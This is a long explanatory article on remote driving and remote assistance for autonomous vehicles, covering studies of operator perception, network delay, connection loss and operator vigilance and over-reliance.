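In a car, the steering wheel usually gets harder to turn as the sideways force on the tyres increases in a bend, and it pulls back towards the centre. If the wheel turns easily on a slippery road, the tyres may have poor grip. The wheel in a control room has no mechanical connection to the tyres, so any resistance has to come from a spring or a motor.

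Slope is easy to miss on a screen because a camera fixed to the car tilts with it, while the operator's chair stays level. A car that slows by 2.5 metres per second every second on a flat road stops from 20 mph in about 16 metres, but with the same braking force it takes about 20 metres on a 5 per cent downhill slope. A truck's load is also hard to judge remotely, because the operator cannot feel how heavily the truck responds, as a driver in the cab can.

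The operator is also in no physical danger. The little evidence available points to unease among remote drivers, not the carelessness one might expect. In *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving* (Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues, 2024), five people drove the same vehicle from inside and remotely. They felt less safe when driving remotely, although they were sitting in an office and the vehicle could do no more than 18 km/h. But feeling unsafe about one's control of a car is different from fearing injury, and the test put no pedestrians at risk.

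Telepresence is researchers' term for the feeling of being where the vehicle is. It may help an operator to take the street seriously, but even when it is convincing, it does not guarantee accurate judgement.

### Ten trucks and a bathtub

In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023) watched people switch between monitoring, assistance and driving in one simulated job. They recruited 15 employees of the truck maker Scania, most of whom worked on automated or remotely operated vehicles. Each looked after ten trucks running between two transport hubs. One desk had a mouse, a keyboard and speakers for monitoring and assistance, and another had a steering wheel and pedals. After about 15 minutes of introduction and practice, participants worked for around an hour and a half while describing their thoughts aloud.

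When monitoring, the operators had to keep the trucks evenly spaced, which depended little on a realistic view of the road. Most preferred a diagram of the time gaps to the geographical map. Several still overlooked incoming alerts, although each appeared in three places on the screen with a sound.

Participants had to look more closely at the scene when they assisted a truck. In one event, a bathtub blocked parts of the lanes in both directions, and a truck sent a request to cross the line at the side of the road. The participant had camera pictures and the truck's planned route, and had to decide whether to approve the request, but the truck did the steering.

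Participants drove the trucks in the other two problems that needed a person's help. In one, the truck's sensors could not confirm that a large puddle was safe, so the participant drove it through. In the other, the participant had to drive the truck to a loading bay. Participants found it hard to get an overview from the narrow picture and said this made them feel less safe. One concluded that the only option was to trust the system, but would have preferred more information. The study also raised the question of who would be responsible if an operator hit something that the available information had not shown.

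Participants had a narrow view of the road, and while driving they rarely used the additional camera views, which were at the assistance desk, out of easy reach of the steering wheel. Andersson and colleagues identified what operators missed, but they could not determine how much worse the operators drove without it because they did not test a wider view or compare the simulator with a real cab.

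### Headsets instead of monitors

A virtual-reality headset can fill more of the operator's vision and let them look around by turning their head. In 2017, Bout and colleagues considered using one to support shared automated vehicles. In 2018, Georg and colleagues compared a headset with conventional monitors in a real car over a 4G network. Their study had eight participants, according to Kuczma and colleagues' survey of earlier work, so only large differences would have been reliable.

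*Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues, 2023) cites Hosseini and Lienkamp's finding that a headset view built from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, significantly improved performance in precise driving tasks.

Their own three experiments were less encouraging. In the first, they copied a working control station for four vehicles, including its monitors, into virtual reality. Sixteen participants watched for traffic jams on a vehicle's route, low batteries and frozen camera pictures. In some sessions they also drove a simulated car. When participants only monitored, they reacted about as quickly in the headset but missed 7.6 per cent more alerts. Overall, they reported a 16.5 per cent higher workload in the headset.

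The headset in this experiment mostly reproduced flat monitors, so it could do little to restore depth or a sense of the street. The experiment is a fair test of whether a headset could replace a wall of screens, but a weaker test of whether it could improve remote driving.

In the second experiment, 24 people monitored vehicles on a layout designed for that job alone. On a physical screen, the new layout cut reaction times by 11.6 per cent and workload by about 15 per cent compared with the old station. Neither gain carried over to the headset, and participants complained of its weight and blurred edges. Another 24 people then tried a newer headset, and half of them preferred it. Their reaction times matched those on the physical screen, so the better hardware had probably removed the earlier headset's disadvantage without giving the newer one an advantage over the screen.

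### Does restoring feeling improve the driving?

In *A Motion for No Motion*, Schippers, Schrank and colleagues (2025) tested motion feedback with 20 people and a real Toyota Prius. Each participant drove from inside the car, from a remote station whose seat reproduced the car's movements, and from the same station with the seat still. They followed a lane, passed an obstacle, stopped at a line and drove over bumps on a track about 50 metres long, with a speed limit of 11 km/h.

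The moving seat made no significant difference to speed, steering, acceleration, workload, telepresence or self-rated situation awareness. Participants rated their perception of the road surface higher with it (p = 0.034). A real effect is plausible, but this was one of seven items in that questionnaire, so the result could also be due to chance.

Remote driving was clearly worse than driving from inside the car, whether the remote driver's seat stayed still or moved. Workload scores were about 70 per cent higher with the seat still and more than 80 per cent higher with it moving. Remote drivers also stopped further from the line, but they stayed near the centre of the lane about as well as they had in the car.

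Schippers and colleagues call motion feedback redundant at low speed, but their experiment had only 20 participants and could have missed a modest benefit, so "unproven" would be safer. DLR, the German research centre that took part, also limits the conclusion to slow driving in its 2025 statement, *Study on remote driving of vehicles*. Schippers and colleagues cite simulator studies in which motion prevented unrealistically hard braking and reduced steering corrections. Vay's drivers might benefit in both ways on streets with limits of up to 35 mph, but an experiment at 11 km/h cannot show whether they would.

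Nausea was not a serious problem in the Delft experiment, since nobody reached the level at which the researchers would have stopped, but they had excluded people very prone to motion sickness. Passengers may be worse off than the operator. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which passengers felt significantly more motion sick when the driver was remote. The study attributed this to faster steering movements.

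Zhao and colleagues tested steering feedback with five drivers, who steered between cones and along a marked line. The wheel gave no resistance, resistance calculated from a model of the tyres, or resistance based on the current in the car's steering motor. The third version also passed on vibrations from the road.

Drivers had the least confidence and felt least safe without steering resistance, both in the car and remotely. The vibrations made remote driving feel most real, but the smoother, calculated resistance gave drivers more confidence. The same force also felt stronger remotely, with average ratings on a scale from 0 to 5 rising from about 2.5 in the car to 3.2 at the remote station. Copying the car's steering exactly may therefore not be best for a control room.

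In addition to changing remote drivers' impressions, the steering force appeared to affect how quickly they turned the wheel. Even with this feedback, they made larger steering movements and strayed further from the line than when they drove from inside the car. These results are tentative because there were only five participants, and they always drove from inside the car first.

Zhao and colleagues' remote drivers went more slowly than they had in the car, while Schippers and colleagues' went faster. The second result may be due to how speed was limited. The Prius could not exceed 11 km/h when driven remotely, but in the car the participants had to keep to that limit themselves, and a cautious driver would have stayed below it.

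### What sensors can add

Some equipment gives an operator information that a driver lacks. The Prius had eight roof cameras that covered all 360 degrees around it. Kuczma and colleagues' vehicle had a lidar, which works in the dark and measured distances of up to 200 metres in every direction.

Kuczma and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps. Eighteen people, mostly students with little experience of remote operation, drove the vehicle around a 40-metre obstacle course using three different views. One used only cameras, another showed only lidar points from a virtual position above the vehicle, and the third combined the front camera with an overhead lidar view. The operators sat in the same car park as the vehicle, and a short-range radio link carried the video with very little delay.

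| Average result | Cameras | Lidar | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 (higher is better) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Workload, out of 100 (lower is better) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Time for the course | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |

Participants liked the combined view best, but only its usability score was significantly better than that of cameras alone (p = 0.043). Kuczma and colleagues write that the combined view "maximizes safety margins", but the collision figures do not support this. On average, participants hit something more than once per lap with every view. They stopped more precisely with lidar, as one would expect since it measures distance, but the researchers did not report this difference as statistically significant.

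A lidar point cloud can show precise distances, such as the width of a gap, but not the colour of a traffic light, and participants found the lidar-only view the hardest to use. Extra views can also cause problems. Kuczma and colleagues cite a 2004 robot experiment in which adding depth data to video raised workload and reduced performance, and an online study with 150 people in which a view from above sometimes hid important features.

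An accurate view of the gap could help a remote driver steer past the double-parked van by making up for some of the depth that the video lacks. A remote assistant who only has to say whether the van is parked would gain more from a picture sharp enough to show its hazard lights.

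## What does delay do to remote driving and remote advice?

A remote driver who is about to pass the double-parked van sees the oncoming bus where it was a moment ago. If the bus is doing 30 mph and the picture is 300 milliseconds old, the bus is 4 metres closer than it looks. It moves closer still while the driver's command travels to the car.

Remote operation involves two kinds of delay. Video delay is the time between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the operator's screen. Command delay is the time between the operator's action and its effect on the vehicle. Both matter a great deal to a remote driver. They matter little to someone who monitors a fleet map, because a shuttle that has stood still for five minutes will look the same half a second later. Their effect on a remote assistant is harder to judge, and researchers have barely measured it.

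### Where the delay comes from

Video delay starts at the camera. A camera that takes 15 pictures per second takes one every 67 milliseconds, so an event just after one picture is not captured until the next. A computer in the vehicle then compresses, or encodes, the picture, and a modem sends it over the mobile network, a step called the uplink. A computer in the control room decodes the picture, and the monitor shows it at its next refresh, up to 17 milliseconds later on an ordinary 60 Hz screen.

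The operator now has to notice the event and react. The command then travels back over the downlink, and the motors that turn the wheels or apply the brakes need time to move, a step called actuation.

A vehicle can be slow to act on a remote steering command even after receiving it. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving on a 5G mobile network. The network and the steering system together delayed the response by as much as 750 milliseconds. The paper attributes this delay mainly to the vehicle, so a faster network would do little to reduce it in a similar car.

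The distance a vehicle covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in front of a remotely driven car. The table is based on an assumed video delay of 300 milliseconds, reaction time of one second and command delay of 80 milliseconds. It excludes the time the brakes need to respond.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | Distance at 10 mph (4.5 m/s) |
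|---|---|---|---|
| Video delay | 0.30 s | 4.2 m | 1.3 m |
| Reaction | 1.00 s | 13.9 m | 4.5 m |
| Command delay | 0.08 s | 1.1 m | 0.4 m |
| Total before braking | 1.38 s | 19.2 m | 6.2 m |

A driver in the car would need the same second to react, so the two delays add 5.3 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h. If the driver in the car braked firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, and stopped just short of the pedestrian, the remotely driven car, braking equally hard, would reach the same spot at about 31 km/h.

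The 50 km/h column is only an illustration, because both delays come from Motional, whose operators give advice rather than drive, mostly to vehicles that are stationary or moving very slowly. Remote driving at around 50 km/h does exist, since Vay's drivers use streets with limits of up to 35 mph (56 km/h), but Vay's delays may be quite different.

### Why steering becomes unstable

Delay also disturbs steering when there is no emergency. If the car drifts to the right, the remote driver steers left, but the picture still shows the car on the right, so the driver keeps steering. By the time the picture shows the car back in the middle of the lane, the car itself has gone too far left. The driver then corrects in the other direction, again for too long, and the car starts to weave.

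A simple model shows when this happens. Let y be the car's distance from the middle of the lane, and suppose that the driver moves the car back at a rate proportional to the distance on the screen:

dy/dt = −k × y(t − T)

k describes how briskly the driver corrects, and T is the total delay, including the driver's own. If k is 1 per second, the car returns smoothly to the middle as long as T is below 0.37 seconds (1/e divided by k). Above that, it overshoots and swings back. Above 1.57 seconds (π/2 divided by k), each swing is larger than the last. A driver who corrects twice as briskly can tolerate half as much delay.

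A real car is harder to control than the model, because turning the wheel changes the car's direction before it changes its position. Higher speed adds to the difficulty, because the sideways acceleration from the same turn of the wheel grows with roughly the square of the speed. A correction that is gentle at 10 mph is therefore violent at 50 mph.

Based on the model, a remote driver should probably steer gently. Gentle steering works on an open road, but it's less useful behind the van, where the car has to swing out and back within a short distance.

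Another solution is for the operator to make a small movement, stop, wait for the picture to catch up, and then make the next one. Researchers call this move-and-wait and associate it with Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell's 1963 experiments on delayed remote control. *Far Out* (Graf, 2024), a dissertation on displays for remote driving, reports that Sheridan and Ferrell found tasks took longer as the delay increased. It also reports that people turn to move-and-wait when the delay exceeds about one second.

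Move-and-wait prevents the weaving because the operator never corrects an error that the car has already corrected. However, ten small movements with a one-second wait after each take at least ten seconds longer than one continuous movement. The extra time is acceptable in a depot, but on our street it could leave the car standing across the centre line while the bus approaches.

### What the 300-millisecond figure rests on

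People often quote 300 milliseconds as the delay at which remote driving becomes dangerous. Senator Markey's office did so in 2026, citing *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019). *Teleoperation* measured the driving performance and perceived workload of 28 people who drove several scenarios in a simulator. Delay worsened both their driving and their impressions of it, and their driving had already deteriorated at around 300 milliseconds.

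This is good evidence that a 300-millisecond delay is a problem, but it doesn't establish a limit. People who drive worse in a simulator would not necessarily be dangerous on a road, and the shortest delay at which a study can detect a difference depends on the number of participants and the delays tested. Markey's office also doesn't specify whether the figure refers to video delay or to the whole loop, although it discusses the companies' one-way delays in the same passage.

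Later studies found trouble at similar delays, with different tasks and different definitions. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people controlled a mobile robot. They first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. The researchers also concluded that people stop slowing down beyond about 400 milliseconds, because speeds at 400 and 500 did not differ significantly (p = 0.25). I would put little weight on that second threshold

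The reported statistics imply only ten participants. The confidence interval for the change between 400 and 500 milliseconds (−0.009 to 0.047) overlaps most of the interval for the change between 200 and 300 milliseconds (0.008 to 0.056), so people may have slowed by the same amount in both cases.

The simulations in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) produced a sharper drop. Vehicles completed fewer than half of their routes once the one-way video delay reached somewhere between 150 and 225 milliseconds. With longer delays they weaved, overshot and left their lanes, much as the simple model predicts, and adding command delay worsened their driving. But the steering was poor even in the baseline condition, where vehicles were more than 2.3 metres (over half the width of a typical lane) off their line 5 per cent of the time, so a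 steadier driver might have coped with more delay.

The 5G researchers set a limit on speed instead, judging their system safe below 20 km/h. They chose this limit after seeing the delays and did not test it by counting crashes.

Any limit on delay should depend on the vehicle's speed. Suppose a car has 85 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane and points 3 degrees off course. It leaves the lane after 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h and after 3.6 seconds at 10 mph (16 km/h). The same delay therefore uses up three times as much of the available time at 50 km/h.

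### Constant and varying delay

Drivers can learn to allow for a constant delay by steering a little early. They cannot do this if the delay changes unpredictably, for example from 100 milliseconds to 400 a second later. Graf cites experiments by Lane and colleagues with delays of up to three seconds, in which a long but fixed delay did less harm than a shorter, varying one. Lane and colleagues found no significant loss of performance with delays below one second, which shows how much the threshold for harm depends on the task.

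Graf also cites a study in which an extra 225 milliseconds of delay raised errors by 214 per cent and movement time by 64 per cent. Those figures match MacKenzie and Ware's 1993 experiment on pointing with a computer mouse, so they are weak evidence about cars.

Engineers can make a varying delay constant by holding back the pictures that arrive early. If delays vary between 100 and 300 milliseconds, the software can show every picture when it is 300 milliseconds old. The video becomes steady, but nearly all of it is older than it needs to be. Nuro, by contrast, wrote to the senator that its system for remote assistants reduces this kind of buffering. That seems sensible for people who do not steer, but a remote driver might prefer the steadier picture.

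Many laboratory studies, including Graf's own, use a constant delay, so they probably underestimate how hard remote driving is on a mobile network, where the delay can change as the car moves or as other people use the same mast.

### When the picture behind an answer is old

Delay can make a remote assistant's answer wrong, but the assistant does not steer, so delay cannot make the car weave. Suppose the assistant has to judge whether a road worker is waving the car through. The assistant sees the worker signal "go" on the delayed video and says yes, but the worker has since turned to stop the traffic.

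In 2026 the companies disclosed the following one-way delays for remote assistance, in their letters or in later correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, U.S. centres | 150 ms (median) | Not disclosed |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms (median) | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not disclosed |
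| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Not disclosed | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The most important gap is Tesla's, because it is the only one of the seven companies whose staff may drive a car directly.

The figures are also hard to compare. Waymo defines latency as the time needed to transmit information between the vehicle and the operator, which may leave out delays from the camera, the encoding and the screen. Other companies may have included some of these delays.

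Waymo and Senator Markey disagree about how much distance affects delay. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters more, because its two U.S. centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replies that Waymo's overseas staff have a delay two-thirds longer than its domestic staff do. Distance explains only part of that difference. Light in a glass fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to travel the roughly 11,000 kilometres between California and the Philippines, which is about half of the extra 100 milliseconds.

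For advice, the assistant's thinking time usually matters more than either figure. A Waymo request takes only a few seconds on average, but the street can change in that time. A cyclist at 15 mph covers about 1.7 metres in 250 milliseconds and 33 metres in five seconds. An assistant who studies the road behind the car, turns to the van and then approves a path may be relying on a view of the cyclist that is several seconds old, even if the video is nearly live.

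The companies say that the ADS checks remote advice against the current scene. Zoox's general counsel wrote that even if an operator's video or audio is out of date, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo adds that requests for remote advice are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance.

That check can catch a cyclist who has entered the suggested path, but it may miss a change in something the ADS could not interpret, such as the road worker's signal. Markey's office suggested that delay may have contributed to the school-bus error, but offered no evidence that it did.

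One safeguard is to give each answer an expiry time. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands, though its letter does not specify how soon a command expires. The right expiry time would depend on the question, since "the van is parked" may stay true for minutes but "the worker is waving you through" for only a second or two.

This may also be why nobody has a latency threshold for advice. According to Markey's office, no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. Researchers could look for a threshold by delaying recorded requests by different amounts and counting how often the assistant's answer was no longer true when it arrived. They would probably need a separate result for each type of question.

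### Making up for the delay

A predictive display draws an outline over the delayed video to show a remote driver where the car is now. Software estimates that position from the car's last known speed and rate of turn. Some versions also predict where other road users have moved, which is harder because a pedestrian's movements are less predictable than the car's. No version can show a child who came into view after the camera captured the image.

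Graf improved the estimate of the car's position by adding the driver's latest steering commands, which are available in the control room before they reach the car. In a simulated double lane change at 15 km/h, with a delay of 200 milliseconds in each direction, the predicted position was about 7 per cent more accurate than with the existing method.

Graf combined the outline with a stopping corridor, an idea from Chen's earlier work. The corridor marks the strip of road the car needs to stop, even if the connection fails. Its length covers the video delay, the driver's reaction, the command delay, the time the brakes take to act and the braking distance. Graf used 0.4 seconds in total for the video and command delays and 1.15 seconds for reaction and brake activation. With these values, a car at 15 km/h travels 6.5 metres before it starts to slow down. If something is standing in the corridor,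 the driver knows that the car is going too fast.

Thirty-two people tested the combined display in a simulator, driving at 15 km/h with a constant round-trip delay of 400 milliseconds. They changed lanes between cones and made emergency stops, doing each task five times with the display and five times without it.

The benefits were modest. Drivers hit 0.74 fewer cones per run with the display, but they still hit about six. The reported result (t = −1.87, p < 0.05) is significant only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.07. In the emergency stop, drivers with the display stopped 56 centimetres further from the line. Graf counts this as a safer margin, which is fair if the line stands for another vehicle, but it is an error if the aim is to stop at the line.

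Drivers also reported less workload, and thermal camera measurements supported this. The difference between forehead and nose temperature, which tends to grow with mental effort, was 0.2 to 0.3°C smaller with the display. That may be the more convincing result, although drivers had no moving traffic to watch on the simulated road.

Driving more slowly is the simplest remedy. The distance a car covers during the delay is proportional to its speed, and its braking distance is proportional to the square of its speed. The people who controlled the mobile robot slowed down as the delay grew, and Tesla limits speed with a 10 mph cap. However, a slow car can be a hazard in fast traffic.

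The operator can also send the car a path instead of steering it. The ADS then follows the path using its own sensors and makes quick corrections with almost no delay. The path may still be out of date when it arrives, so delay causes the problems of remote advice instead of those of remote driving. This method also requires an ADS that can follow the path, and it may be unable to if a sensor has failed.

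Few studies directly compare steering a vehicle with giving it a path under the same delay. The closest evidence comes from *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), in which operators set a heading and a speed and software helped the vehicle hold them. Without this help, at a delay of 500 milliseconds, one wheel ended up 15 centimetres outside the lane on a banked road. Deviations were considerably smaller with the software. The vehicle never went faster than 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace, and each result is an average of only three runs, so the test is weak evidence about driving on a street.

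### When the connection fails

A lost connection is a delay of unknown length, and the operator may not notice it at once. If the car is stationary on a quiet street, a frozen picture looks much like a live one, and a remote assistant could approve a path based on an outdated image. A running clock on the video would help the operator notice the freeze.

Designers have to choose how long the vehicle waits before it treats the link as lost. During a half-second wait, a remotely driven car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres with nobody in control. But a car that reacts to every brief gap in the connection will keep stopping unnecessarily, possibly in front of other traffic.

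The effect of losing the link depends on who was driving. With remote assistance, the ADS is still driving. Waymo says in its letter that its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's vehicles drive to a safe position and stop if they lose the link while someone is helping them. Motional says they could operate safely without the link, but that it stops them as a precaution and to keep track of its fleet.

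During remote driving, a failed link leaves the car without a driver. Tesla says that it checks connection quality before it accepts commands, but does not explain in its letter what the car does if the link fails halfway through a manoeuvre. If our car is passing the van at that moment, braking leaves it in the path of the bus. An ADS that was following an approved path might be able to finish the pass, but one that handed over because it could not cope with the street may have no safe path to follow.

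Markey's office similarly argues that the companies' plans for remote assistance depend on a vehicle being able to reach a minimal risk condition without help, even though it may have requested help because its software could not determine what to do.

Even a successful stop may not be safe for everyone else. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that the minimal risk condition is based on the assumption that less movement means less risk. This is true if the people around the vehicle can adapt to a stationary car, but not if the car is blocking an ambulance.

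News reports, public hearings and city records describe incidents in which autonomous vehicles blocked traffic. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the traffic lanes of narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. The city's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops that blocked buses and trams. In Austin, several vehicles pulled over because of severe weather, as their safety response required, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

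The collection shows that such stops happen, but not how often. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. They do not show that a lost connection caused these stops, and a few of their cases have little to do with stopping, such as a car that police pulled over for driving at night without headlights.

One proposed remedy is more help from remote operators, who could get a badly placed car moving again if the link works. If the link has failed, the car needs to have stopped in a good place on its own, or someone on the street needs a quick way to move it.

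## Can people stay alert when the vehicles rarely need them?

Good cameras and a fast network help little if the operator has stopped paying attention. As an ADS improves, its operators have less to do, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at staying alert for rare events.

An operator who has watched a fleet map for an hour may fail to notice that a shuttle has stopped. People get worse at detecting rare signals over time, which is called the vigilance decrement. Another operator may notice the stop at once but not understand it, because the ADS made every decision that led up to it. Researchers call this loss of understanding, and the slow recovery that follows, the out-of-the-loop problem. Operators may also fail to check the ADS's plans because they are nearly always sound, which is called over-reliance. For example, an operator may not look for oncoming traffic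 before approving a car's plan to pass our double-parked van.

### Missing the signal

During the Second World War, aircrew searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights. *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, reports that these trained and motivated observers missed more submarine blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

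In Mackworth's clock test (1948), a pointer moved around a blank dial, one small step per second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it moved two steps at once, and the participant had to press a key. People missed roughly one double step in six during the first half hour and one in four during the second. They got only slightly worse over the remaining hour.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. This is a little strong, since Mackworth's participants still caught about seven in ten double steps at the end of two hours. That detection rate would, however, be too low for a control room when a car is about to hit someone.

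People can also miss signals for different reasons. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell a signal from a non-signal (sensitivity) from how sure the person wants to be before responding. Suppose an operator at first reports 84 per cent of real problems and raises a false alarm for 2 per cent of harmless scenes. An hour later, the figures are 74 per cent and 1 per cent. The usual measure of sensitivity is

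d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It barely changes, from 3.05 to 2.97, so the operator can still recognise a problem but has become more reluctant to report one. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 2 per cent, d′ would have fallen to 2.70, and the operator would really have become worse at telling problems from harmless scenes. A sharper picture might help with that, but not with reluctance.

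In one respect, a fleet map is easier to watch than Mackworth's clock. The clock's double step was over almost at once, but a stalled shuttle remains stalled, so an operator whose attention lapses can still notice it later. A car rolling past a stopped school bus is more like the double step, because the operator has only a few seconds to notice it.

Psychologists disagree about how much of the vigilance decrement comes from laboratory conditions. According to Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, Hancock blamed typical laboratory displays, which bore people and reduce their sense of control in ways a real workplace may not. Warm and his colleagues argued that better displays would not solve the problem, because automation keeps shifting people from active control to supervision. In 2005, an experiment by Warm's group found a decrement in a task with unmanned aircraft.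 This result makes it harder to attribute the decrement only to artificial laboratory tasks, but it doesn't show how quickly performance would decline in a robotaxi control room.

The vigilance decrement, the decline in attention as people watch for rare signals, is mainly a risk in remote monitoring. A remote driver is too busy driving to wait for signals, and the car usually alerts a remote assistant.

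### Watching without understanding

The out-of-the-loop problem can affect someone who never looks away from the screen. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, software that helped with the decisions or made them. They varied how much control each person kept, then made the software fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley later explained that participants had perceived the information just as well but understood less of what it meant.

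The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who watch software choose between two routes do not have to work out why one is better, as they would if they were choosing themselves. Similarly, an operator who watches the ADS hold the car behind the van, instead of making that decision, may not know whether it is waiting for the oncoming bus or the cyclist, or has misclassified the van as the end of a queue.

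A person who took no part in a decision may not know the reason for it, even in the first minute, when they are fully awake. This gap can therefore appear much sooner than the vigilance decrement. It remains hidden until the automation needs help, and then it slows the person's response. The length of the delay on a real street is uncertain, because Endsley and Kiris tested students on a fairly simple task.

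A remote assistant who connects only on request was not monitoring the vehicle beforehand. The assistant therefore has the same gap in understanding as someone who watched passively, but more alertness would not fill it.

### Approving without checking

An operator who relies too much on the ADS may be awake and know what it is planning, but not check whether the plan is right. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which they follow its incorrect recommendations. A fleet monitor who assumes that a car will always signal when it needs help risks an error of omission, while an assistant who approves a faulty path makes an error of commission.

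Assistants can easily form a habit of approving paths without checking them. Suppose an assistant handles 200 requests in a shift and the ADS proposes a sound path in 199. An assistant who approves every path without looking is right 99.5 per cent of the time and answers faster than a colleague who checks. A manager could not tell from their speed or accuracy on an ordinary day which of the two to worry about.

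Over-reliance therefore depends less on how long the operator has been watching than on how long the automation has worked well. It could build up over weeks of good advice and then lead the operator to approve a bad suggestion with a single click. Poor information can also cause it, as with the Scania participant who saw no option but to trust the system.

Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. She also doubts that employers can force people to pay attention by making them keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Remote operators could easily press a compulsory "I have checked the oncoming lane" button without looking.

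### The tasks that designers leave behind

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, but much of her argument applies to driverless cars. Designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be difficult and to arise when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average but gets less practice.

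She begins with manual skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate, much like a remote driver who corrects too sharply on delayed video. Because unused skills fade, a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. For example, as of February 2026, operators had used Waymo's tool for moving a stranded car onto the shoulder only in training, so the first one to need it will be working beside fast traffic with no experience of using it in a real incident. The argument applies less to Vay's staff, who drive remotely as their ordinary job.

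Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge notes that plant operators may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has to act at once cannot do this and must decide with very little information.

Companies install a computer because it considers more information and decides faster than a person, but then ask a person to confirm that its decisions are correct. Bainbridge argues that nobody can do this in real time, and that the person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. An automatic controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an ADS that steers against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre could look normal on the operator's screen until it can no longer hold its lane.

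She supports her argument with examples from industry, some of them anecdotes, rather than with an experiment. She mentions a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. But she also predicts that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training people, which engineers might not expect.

Unlike many industrial plants, cars can usually stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and contrasts such cases with an aircraft in flight. A driverless taxi on a quiet street is closer to a plant that can easily be shut down, but when it is halfway past the van with the bus approaching, it is closer to the aircraft.

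### Four hours with almost nothing to do

An operator on a quiet shift has a phone, colleagues and perhaps lunch within reach. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues recreated these conditions for *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Thirty people worked in groups of three in a mock control centre for four hours, and each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles. Software planned the vehicles' movements, while the operators chose areas to search, identified targets and approved attacks on hostile ones.

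The researchers made the work very dull. The software prompted operators to consider a new plan only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Just one of the four targets became available each hour. The room had food, magazines and internet access.

Measurements show that the mission required the operators' input for just under 2 per cent of the time, or about four and a half minutes. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* gives a figure of 5 per cent. The operators actually worked for about 11 per cent of the time, mostly on plans and searches that nobody had asked for, and this share was similar in all three groups. Even so, video recordings showed that they were distracted for almost half of the session.

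Participants' attention to the screen fell over the four hours, but they generally reacted faster to the system's prompts. If they really did react faster while watching less, practice may be the reason. The result suggests that a bored operator can still respond to an alert, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a problem without one.

MIT News overstated the evidence when it reported that operators performed better with a little distraction. The researchers did not assign some people to be distracted and others to concentrate, so they could not show that distraction improved performance. According to the same article, the best performer paid the most attention. The runner-up was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1 per cent less, because he looked back regularly.

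Cummings and colleagues also report that four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the other two descriptions, because the four would have to include the person described as most attentive. Either way, a distracted person could do well at this task.

The runner-up's strategy worked partly because the vehicles needed almost an hour to cross the map, so a problem would usually still be there when he looked back. It would probably also work for a shuttle stalled in a depot, but it would not work when a cyclist reaches a moving car within five seconds.

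### Does more automation always mean less awareness?

Many researchers expect more automation to improve performance while it works but leave people worse off when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) base their argument on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, such as software that only interprets information and software that also recommends an action.

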